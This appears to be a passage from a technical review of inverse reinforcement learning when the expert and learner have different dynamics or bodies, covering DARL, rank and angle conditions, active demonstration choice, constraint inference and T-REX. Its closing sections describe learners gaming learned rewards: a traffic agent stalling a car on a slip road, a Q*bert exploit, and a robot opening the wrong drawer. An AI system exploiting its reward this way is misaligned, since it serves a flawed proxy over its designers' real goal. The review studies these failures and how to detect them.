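Other details also make the numbers less exact than they look. One appendix lists 16 demonstrations for the ant test, and another lists 32. The table's score of −29.9 for the policy copied from GAIL is the original paper's score for the maze, not the ant. Ni and colleagues report a score of 232.5 for f-IRL with up to 50 demonstrations, but this is the best single run, so it isn't comparable with an average. The repeat still supports the main finding that a state-only reward can make the disabled ant crawl, but the typical score in the repeat is less than half of what the true reward achieves.

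### Can a transferable reward include actions?

Many real tasks have rewards that depend on actions, such as the helicopter's penalty on control inputs and the hitting task's penalty on torque. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argue that a state-only reward is too strict an assumption for such environments. Their method, DARL, lets the reward depend on the action but tries to remove what the action reveals about the next state.

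DARL is based on GAIL, with a change to what the discriminator receives:

1. One network encodes the state and a separate network encodes the action. A single network for both could work out where the action leads.
2. A third network tries to predict the next state from the two codes.
3. The encoders train to help the discriminator recognise the expert while making the third network's predictions fail.

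If the codes contain no information about the next state, the discriminator can't compute the term γΦ(T(s, a)) that caused the problem in the two-action example. Formally, the encoders minimise an upper bound on the mutual information between the codes and the next state, a measure of how much one reveals about the other.

DARL also addresses a problem unrelated to dynamics. A discriminator trains against a policy that keeps improving, so by the end of training it may no longer correctly classify the poor behaviour of an untrained policy. A new learner starts out behaving this way and can get misleading rewards. DARL therefore combines discriminators from many stages of training.

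Luo and colleagues tested DARL on four simulated tasks with changed dynamics. They report that its rewards agreed better with the true reward than those of leading adversarial methods, and that its learners earned higher returns. These results are encouraging, but DARL has no guarantee like the one for state-only rewards. The penalty for an action is also hard to separate from the action's effect. A harder push uses more energy and moves the robot further, so an encoder that removes information about how far the robot will move may also remove information about the energy used.

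Before DARL, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also learned a reward that depends on both states and actions, together with a shaping term. It bases the shaping term's potential on empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over what happens next.

If designers chose the reward's features by hand, they can replace the effort term before training the learner, as with the wrist and the robot joints. If the reward is instead a neural network that takes actions as input, they can't tell which part of its output reflects effort and which reflects the expert's dynamics.

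### Learning from experts with different dynamics

Observing the task under several dynamics can also expose a misleading reward, as the slower courier did at the flower bed. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that a program can recover the true reward if it can change the dynamics and ask for the expert's behaviour each time. Luo and colleagues object that this is rarely possible in practice.

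In the two-action example, a second expert with swapped actions would take action 2. The action reward wrongly predicts action 1 for this expert, so the program can reject that reward. But it can't reject another wrong reward, which assigns 0, −1 and −2 to the start, goal and dead end, because both experts have to move and this reward still explains their choices.

In 2022 Paul Rolland and colleagues studied when two experts are enough to recover a reward. Their condition assumes that the experts share the reward and that the program knows their complete policies. It also assumes that the experts are entropy-regularised, meaning they make mistakes in the way that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes. A single expert of this kind reveals the reward only up to shaping.

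With two experts, the remaining uncertainty consists of terms that count as shaping under both dynamics. A constant always does. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the constant is the only one if

rank[ E − γP⁰, E − γP¹ ] = 2|S| − 1.

P⁰ and P¹ are the two experts' tables of transition probabilities, and |S| is the number of states. The matrix E copies each state's potential to all its actions, so E − γP turns a potential into a shaping term with its sign reversed. Each dynamics has |S| independent shaping terms. The rank counts the independent terms in the two sets together, and it is at most 2|S| − 1 because both sets contain the constant. A lower rank means that the sets share more than the constant. The two-action example has four states if the end of the task counts as one, so the rank would have to be 7. With the swapped expert added it is only 5, which does not rule out the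 reward that makes a learner wait.

### Why two slightly different experts aren't enough

The rank condition either holds or fails, and knowing that it holds can be misleading when the program has only demonstrations instead of the complete policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with their two-state world, in which the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The first expert's actions have no effect. The second expert's actions also have no effect, except that one action, taken in state 0, makes the expert slightly more likely to stay there. The rank condition holds however slight this effect is.

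The reward with the wrong sign, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, explains the first expert exactly and the second almost exactly. A finite number of demonstrations may not distinguish it from the true reward. In a new environment where actions have strong effects, a learner trained on this reward steers towards state 0, the wrong state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two dynamics are. The shaping terms for each form a flat space, like a line or a plane, and the principal angles describe how far one space is tilted against the other. The first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constant. The second angle, θ₂, shows how well the two experts can separate the reward from everything else. If each expert's behaviour falls short of optimal under the recovered reward by at most ε̂, then under any new dynamics the learner loses at most

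ε = ε̂ / [ η σ sin²(θ₂/2) ]

of the true reward. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on how random the experts' behaviour is. At an angle of 90 degrees, dividing by sin²(θ₂/2) doubles the error. At 10 degrees it multiplies the error by about 132.

This result holds for any dynamics with the same states and actions, provided that agents reach every state often enough. The bound is too loose to be a practical guide. For the usual kind of entropy, it includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1−γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is 4¹², or nearly 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the conditions are sufficient for the worst case and that it remains open whether the constants can be smaller. The bound still shows that larger differences between the experts make a reward more transferable, and that the guarantee is weaker when the experts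 are nearly deterministic.

With only one expert, there is a guarantee for dynamics close to the expert's. The learner's loss is at most

ε = (2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) },

where D is the largest distance between two rewards that the program considers, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the expert's dynamics and the learner's. More demonstrations can reduce ε̂ but not θ_max. This gives some meaning to the "mild" differences that Arora and Doshi thought a reward could survive, although it measures mildness by angles between shaping terms and not by anything visible about the bodies.

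A grid experiment agrees with the theory. The agent usually moves where it intends to, but with some probability the wind pushes it one cell further. One expert had a north wind and the other an east wind. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour varied the probability of a push from 1 to 100 per cent and the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. They then used the recovered reward to train learners in a south wind, and learners in still air whose actions were shifted so that each command moved them in a different direction. In both tests the reward transferred better when the experts' winds were stronger, because stronger winds from different directions make the experts' dynamics differ more. The shifted actions are a larger version of the swapped actions above, and here a reward that could depend on actions still transferred.

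### Choosing the dynamics for the next demonstration

If a laboratory can change the dynamics, it can also choose the changes that would reveal most. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robotics laboratory that can cheaply vary the mass or friction of objects, while every demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Their program starts with a fixed list of available dynamics and works in two phases:

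1. In the warm-up, ask for demonstrations under each dynamics in turn, until the estimate of the reward is good enough to guide the choice.
2. From then on, ask for a demonstration under the dynamics that would add the most information to what the program already has, and update the reward each time.

Observing an expert under given dynamics reveals more about the reward when a change in the reward would change the best policy more. In a maze with a fork between two goals, the expert's path shows which goal the expert prefers. After several such mazes, another one adds little, and a maze with a third goal becomes more useful.

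The guarantee applies to a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. With n rounds and m demonstrations per round, the learner's worst loss over all the dynamics on the list is, up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

d⋆ · d_U / (n·m).

Here d_U is the number of independent parts of the reward that the listed dynamics can reveal, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. If most of the listed dynamics are redundant, a program that goes through them in turn has a weaker guarantee, because it keeps collecting demonstrations that reveal little.

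For dynamics that aren't on the list, the bound has a second term for parts of the reward that none of the listed dynamics reveal. More demonstrations can't reduce this term. For example, a laboratory that varies only friction may never learn how much the expert minds dropping an object.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each program had ten dynamics and 100 demonstrations to learn from, and was then tested on 1,000 new dynamics. The table shows the worst loss multiplied by 100, and lower is better. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of dynamics. In the "unevenly different" sets, some pairs were similar and others very different.

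| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned from one dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning from one dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One robust policy, copied from several dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

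The variety of the demonstrations mattered much more than how the program chose them, at least when the dynamics all differed from one another by about the same amount. In those sets, active choice barely improved on taking each dynamics in turn. It helped more when some of the dynamics were redundant.

In the rows for a single dynamics, the learned reward did worse on new dynamics than a cloned policy did. The reward in these tests had a separate weight for every combination of state and action, which leaves the most room for shaping. So Russell's argument that rewards transfer better than policies holds only if the program has recovered the right reward, or one close enough to it.

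In a second test, the program had 100 random mazes with three goals. Without the warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance of taking the mazes in turn with 100. This fivefold saving is the main result, but the guarantee applies only with the warm-up, and that version caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. Nobody can calculate the right warm-up length in advance, because it depends on the unknown reward. Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget.

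The program often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the ordinary cells. Typical demonstrations rarely supply this information, since few people would think to record an expert who can't do the task.

### One reward and one set of states

These theorems assume that all the experts have the same reward and that everyone has the same states. Both assumptions matter a great deal when bodies differ.

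People with different bodies may well violate the first condition. A strong person and a weak person carrying boxes can agree on where the boxes should go but disagree on how much effort a shortcut is worth. If a program assumes that they share one reward, it has to attribute the difference in effort to something else, such as a dislike of stairs. Villin and colleagues, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, allow for experts who are somewhat suboptimal for the shared reward, but the guarantee then weakens as the mismatch grows.

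It is safer to keep the same person and vary the dynamics, for instance by giving them different tools, as in the videos of people moving pens. Tweezers change what the person can do, but presumably not where the person wants the pens to go.

The second assumption excludes more cases. It holds in the grid, where a cell is the same for every agent, and for the disabled ant, which still has a position, a speed and the same joints. A car and a van both have a position and a speed, but only the car has a clutch. A human hand and a two-fingered gripper have even less in common. The theorems compare two tables of transition probabilities with the same rows and columns, so when the bodies have different joints, there is no matching second table from which to calculate the angle.

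If a reward depends only on the state, the learner's actions don't have to match the expert's. Once the program has the true reward for every state, any learner that moves among the same states can use it, whatever its motors are. Rewards based on an object's position work this way. Some penalties for actions can also be expressed through the state. For example, a reward that depends on the remaining battery charge penalises wasteful movements without taking the movements themselves as input.

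The state has to include everything the expert cares about and everything that determines what happens next. A mug's position, for example, doesn't show whether a hand is holding it, so the same position can lead to a safe mug or a broken one. If the designer adds the grip to the state, the state again includes something that differs between a hand and a gripper, and someone has to solve the correspondence problem before the theorems apply.

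## What if the learner can do less, or more, than the expert?

A learner with a good reward may still be unable to do what the expert did, or it may be able to do much better. The 2004 algorithm suits neither case, because it tries to match the expert's feature totals. A weaker learner can't reach those totals, and matching them would keep a stronger learner from doing better than the expert.

### When the expert's totals are out of reach

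Suppose a learner in an old van imitates an expert in a modern car. The expert's totals on two features, progress and safe gaps, are (8, 6). The van has weak brakes, so the learner can either drive fast with small gaps, for totals of (6, 2), or slowly with large gaps, for (2, 6). Mixing these two policies can produce only totals on the line between those points. The nearest the learner can get to the expert is (5, 3), which is 4.2 away and requires driving fast on three trips out of four.

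The 2004 search then never meets its stopping rule. Its weights settle on (3, 3), the arrow from (5, 3) to (8, 6). Under these weights, both of the van's policies score 24 and the expert scores 42. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an online article, describes such weights as a linear classifier that the learner can't fool, because the van scores below the expert whatever it does.

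If the expert's true weights are (0.2, 0.8), the nearest mixture earns 3.4, while driving slowly on every trip would earn 5.2. So getting as close as possible to the totals is a mistake here, as it was in the flower bed example.

### Staying close to a more able expert

Chen, Monfort and colleagues, in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (2016), no longer require the learner to match the totals. A designer first states a loss, which measures how bad it is for the learner to be in one state while the expert would be in another. The distance between them is a simple choice. The learner then plays a game against an imaginary expert:

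min over π̂, max over π̌ in Ξ, of E[ loss(Ŝ₁, Š₁) + loss(Ŝ₂, Š₂) + … ]

Here π̂ is the learner's policy, and Ŝ₁, Ŝ₂ are the learner's states under its own dynamics. The imaginary expert follows policy π̌ through states Š₁, Š₂ under the real expert's dynamics. Ξ is the set of policies that fit the demonstrations, for example by having the same feature totals. The imaginary expert chooses the policy in Ξ that maximizes the learner's loss, and the learner tries to keep that worst-case loss small. Only the imaginary expert therefore has to match the feature totals, and its body can reach them.

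In an invented example, a robot carries tools for a technician who works along a ten-metre bench. The recordings give only her average position, which is 2 metres from the left end. She might always stand there, or she might spend 80 per cent of her time at the left end and 20 per cent at the right. If the loss is the robot's distance from her, the left end gives the lowest worst-case average, because the robot will be 2 metres from her on average however she divides her time. If the loss is squared distance, the best position is 2 metres from the left end. If a cupboard keeps the robot out of the first metre and the loss is distance, the best position is 1 metre from the left end, and the worst-case average rises to 2.6 metres.

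The program solves the game as follows:

1. Choose weights w for the features.
2. Give each player a few policies and solve this small game.
3. Add each player's best reply to the other's current mixture of policies, and solve again until neither player can improve.
4. Compare the imaginary expert's feature totals with those in the demonstrations, adjust w and return to step 2.

Finding each best reply is an ordinary planning problem. The imaginary expert's reward for a state is the learner's expected loss there plus w·φ(s). The w·φ(s) term pulls the imaginary expert towards the demonstrated behaviour. It resembles the reward in other methods, but the learner never trains on it and plans with the loss alone.

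Chen and colleagues prove that the method is consistent. If the features are so detailed that only the expert's real policy fits the demonstrations, the learner minimises the stated loss against the real expert. This follows almost immediately, because the imaginary expert can then use only the real policy. The theorem therefore assumes the hard part, which is having features that identify that policy. A second theorem is more useful, and shows that if the real policy belongs to Ξ with probability at least 1 − α, the learner's expected loss exceeds the value of the game with probability at most α. In the bench example, the guarantee of 2 metres holds however the technician moves, as long as the estimate of her average position is right.

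Both theorems require known dynamics for both bodies and a loss that adds up over time. The loss must also compare a state of one body with a state of the other, so someone still has to solve a correspondence problem. And if the features contain little information about the expert, the guaranteed loss may be too large to be useful.

The main experiments used a grid of 9 by 9 cells, in which a robot had to reach a target at low cost. Each cell's cost depended on seven features plus random noise. The researchers generated 200 trajectories, trained on half and tested on the rest, and measured how far the learner was from the expert over the whole trip. They compared their method with maximum margin planning in two tests with different bodies:

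- The expert always moved as intended, while the learner's moves succeeded between 90 and 50 per cent of the time.
- The learner had to go round between 20 and 60 obstacles that didn't hinder the expert.

The new method stayed closer to the expert in both tests, and also when the learner and expert had the same body. The researchers present these results as graphs and report only distance from the expert, not the penalty the learner incurred in reaching the target. The tests therefore show that a less able body imitated the expert more closely with the new method, but not whether it did the task better.

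Another test used recordings of a person filming high-school basketball. The program had to choose the camera's horizontal angle from the players' positions, with 23 sequences for training and 23 for testing. Its camera moved more smoothly and had lower errors than those controlled by ordinary regression. Maximum margin planning did so badly that the researchers left it off the chart of errors.

### Close to the expert, or good at the task?

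Staying close to the expert is more or less the task of a camera operator, but not of a delivery robot. Suppose the expert steps over a low wall and waits at the destination, 2 metres from a robot that can't climb the wall. Going round takes the robot 20 seconds at an average of 5 metres from the expert, which adds 100 to its loss. Waiting behind the wall adds only 2 a second. If the recording lasts less than 50 seconds, the robot will minimise its loss by waiting and never deliver the parcel. A robot trained on a reward for arriving would go round at once.

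Closeness doesn't depend on having recovered the right reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that the alternative of preparing for the worst reward that fits the demonstrations fails unless the size of rewards is limited. In its example, an expert chooses one action in one environment and the learner has to act in another. For every policy the learner could choose, some reward consistent with the expert makes the outcome arbitrarily bad, so all policies are equally bad in the worst case. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in the grid because the distance between two robots there is limited.

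### Unable or unwilling?

An expert may never do something because they dislike it, because a rule forbids it, or because they physically can't do it. A more able learner needs to know which, because it should follow the rule but has no reason to copy a physical limit it doesn't share.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) infer constraints instead of rewards. They start with a known reward and a "nominal" model that permits too much, then look for states, actions or features that the expert seems to avoid. They rank these candidates using the maximum entropy formula, in which ruling out some paths makes the rest more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the paths with the highest total probability without ruling out any the expert took.

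Suppose the model predicts that a driver will cross a river by bridge on 50 per cent of trips, by tunnel on 30 per cent and by ferry on 20 per cent. All four recorded trips use the tunnel or the ferry. A constraint against the bridge doubles the probability of each recorded trip, so the four together become 16 times as probable. If even one trip had used the bridge, the program could not have chosen this constraint.

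The program adds constraints one at a time and stops when the next one would barely improve the match with the recordings. In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, it found true constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and hardly anyone would have made that move even without the ban. When it had few demonstrations and needed only a small improvement to keep going, it added constraints that did not exist.

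Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They first learned a reward from people crossing the empty floor, then looked for squares that people avoided once the obstacle was there. The program found the obstacle but also flagged three squares that weren't part of it.

However, constraint inference can't distinguish a rule from a bodily limit. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited". Their example is a car that stays below 100 kilometres an hour because of a speed limit and keeps its acceleration below 4 metres per second squared because of its engine. If a rule and a limit exclude the same paths, they make the recordings equally probable, so no amount of such data can show which one applies.

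The nominal model partly solves this problem. If it already includes the expert's engine, any other limit the program finds is more likely to be a rule. But if the expert has a stiff shoulder that nobody put into the model, the program will infer a rule against using the top shelf. A second expert with a different body also helps, because if a sports car also stays below 100 on the same road, the cause is probably the law rather than the engine.

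If a fast learner treats the limit of the expert's old engine as a rule, it drives more slowly than it could. Mistaking a speed limit for an engine limit is worse, because the learner then breaks the law. When the learner is unsure, it is usually better to keep the constraint and ask the expert.

### Beating the expert with known signs

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) points out that, under the 2004 guarantee, a learner that matches the expert's totals does almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly".

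Their remedy requires the designer to know the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. After reversing the bad features, the designer can assume that every weight is zero or positive and that the weights add up to 1. The learner then looks for the mixture of policies ψ that achieves

v* = max over ψ, min over w, of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

This is the learner's lead over the expert under the least favourable weights. Those weights always fall on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the expert, so the learner tries to make its smallest lead as large as possible.

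When the learner and the expert have the same body, v* can't be negative, because the best policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the expert, and von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order in which the two players choose doesn't affect the value. If v* is positive, the learner does better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

To match the motorway expert with totals of (2, 1) exactly, the learner had to tailgate in the middle lane on a sixth of its trips. If the designer knows that the slow lane and a safe gap are both good, the learner can drop that policy. It can instead drive in the slow lane on 57 per cent of its trips and keep a safe gap on the other 43 per cent. This gives totals of (2.29, 1.29), which are higher than the expert's on both features.

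The theorem doesn't cover the van with weak brakes, but the game still gives a sensible answer. For this van, v* is −3 and the best mixture is (5, 3). If nobody knows the weights, this mixture is a reasonable hedge, since the van never falls more than 3 short of the expert. If the demonstrations show that the expert cares mostly about gaps, the mixture is too cautious.

Syed and Schapire tested their method on a simulated three-lane motorway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

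| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2004 method, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Known signs, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Bad" expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| 2004 method, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Known signs, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Known signs, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

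The method improved on both experts, but the last two rows are identical. With the bad expert, the improvement seems to come mostly from what the designers built into the features, and little from the demonstrations. That expert was also trying to hit cars, so the learner overrode the expert's wishes instead of carrying them out more skilfully. If the designer is unsure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

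### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

A learner can also surpass the expert by learning from the difference between good and bad attempts. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method that uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give the better demonstration in each pair a higher total reward, using the same formula as the preference labels in the sweeping experiment. The reward depends only on what the program observes, not on the demonstrator's actions.

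The reward has to give higher-ranked demonstrations higher scores. It doesn't have to make every demonstration look nearly optimal, so a policy better than all of them can score higher than they do. A reward of zero everywhere fails as soon as one demonstration ranks above another, because it scores them the same. The program compares thousands of short clips from the recordings to get more training data from only a few of them.

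In eight Atari games, the demonstrations were 12 recordings of a partly trained program. The researchers hid the on-screen score so that the network couldn't just read it.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
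| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. This counts only the best of three training runs for each game, so a typical run may do worse. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games when paid online workers ranked the recordings, even though the workers agreed with the true order on just 59 to 88 per cent of the pairs they decided. With recordings of human novices, it beat the best demonstration in three of five games and failed in the other two, which involve mazes.

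The results varied more on simulated robots. Half-Cheetah, trained with T-REX on poor demonstrations, the best of which covered 12.5 units of distance, learned to cover 46.9. Training on the true reward gave 199. The four-legged ant covered only 7.3 units after training on better demonstrations that reached 54.6. In all these tests the learner had the same body as the demonstrator and was more able only in that it trained for longer.

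The learned reward did not always match the true goal. In Pong, it favoured long games over winning. In Q*bert, it matched the true score poorly, and the learner found a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board. The trick happened to earn points, but it would have been a failure if the true goal had been different.

### Where a stronger learner finds the errors

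A learned reward is an estimate, and a learner that searches harder is more likely to find states where the estimate is too high. *GIFT* (2026) warns that a learned reward can assign arbitrary or misleading values to states that its training didn't cover. A 2025 survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, concludes that optimising too hard against a learned reward eventually worsens performance on the true objective.

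Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the best-known systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, training programs of different sizes on nine flawed, hand-written rewards in four simulations. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the programs became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In one case, the reward was the average speed of traffic. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, while large ones stopped it on the slip road so that nobody else had to slow down. For learned rewards, they cite earlier Atari experiments in which programs reached high predicted scores but low real ones.

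In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a neural network that rates a robot's attempt from camera images and a written instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6.

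The same thing happened with a second learned reward, and again when the researchers tested the trained policies on a real arm. In 120 trials, the arm opened the wrong drawer 24.2 per cent of the time after training with Robometer, compared with 8.3 per cent before training and 10.0 per cent after training on true completion.

Standard checks would have missed the problem, because the success rate was rising and Robometer distinguished successes from failures well overall. But it scored wrong-drawer attempts almost as high as successes, with averages of 0.61 and 0.64, while the average across all attempts was 0.32. Most failures were attempts that got nowhere, and their low scores made Robometer look accurate.

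Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula much like the one for maximum entropy. If training penalises departures from the original policy, the ideal new policy multiplies each attempt's frequency by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, any kind of attempt that scores above average becomes more common. For a rough calculation, suppose every attempt gets the average score for its kind and β is 0.5. Successes then rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer attempts from 14 to 23 per cent, while attempts that made no progress become less common.

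The robot opened the wrong drawer even before this training, so a learner can exploit a reward by making a familiar mistake more often, without reaching unfamiliar states. Robometer learned from a large collection of robot recordings rather than one expert's demonstrations, so these figures measure the risk of learned rewards in general.

### How far should the learner stray?

The reason to stay near the demonstrations is that the reward is most reliable there. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common precautions. One is to start from a behavioural clone, which limits early exploration. The other is to add poor or ranked attempts to the data, as T-REX does, so that the reward covers more of what a learner might try. A learner that stays close can still outperform the expert. The Stanford helicopter followed the path its pilot intended and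 flew it better than he did.

The best behaviour may be far from the demonstrations. A learner kept close to them would not have found the MACCEPA's way of hitting or the trick in Q*bert. A learner with a different body may be unable to stay close at all, and a penalty on changed action probabilities has no obvious meaning when the actions differ. A loss on states, like the one Chen and colleagues use, can replace this penalty if both bodies share those states. Caution also does not fix a bad reward. Luo and colleagues found that gentler optimisation only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer attempts.

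Changing the reward did work. After each simulated attempt, the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, made new images and scored those with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no extra reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer attempts rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with the true completion signal.

It therefore seems reasonable to let a learner stray when someone can measure the real outcome separately from the reward, and to keep it close when nobody can and a mistake would be serious. Luo and colleagues also propose a check before training. A person or a simulator labels the original policy's attempts, and the designers reject the reward if a known kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, seven of them before training began, and took at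 most 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It can catch only failures that the original policy already produces and someone has thought to label, so it would not have revealed the trick in Q*bert.
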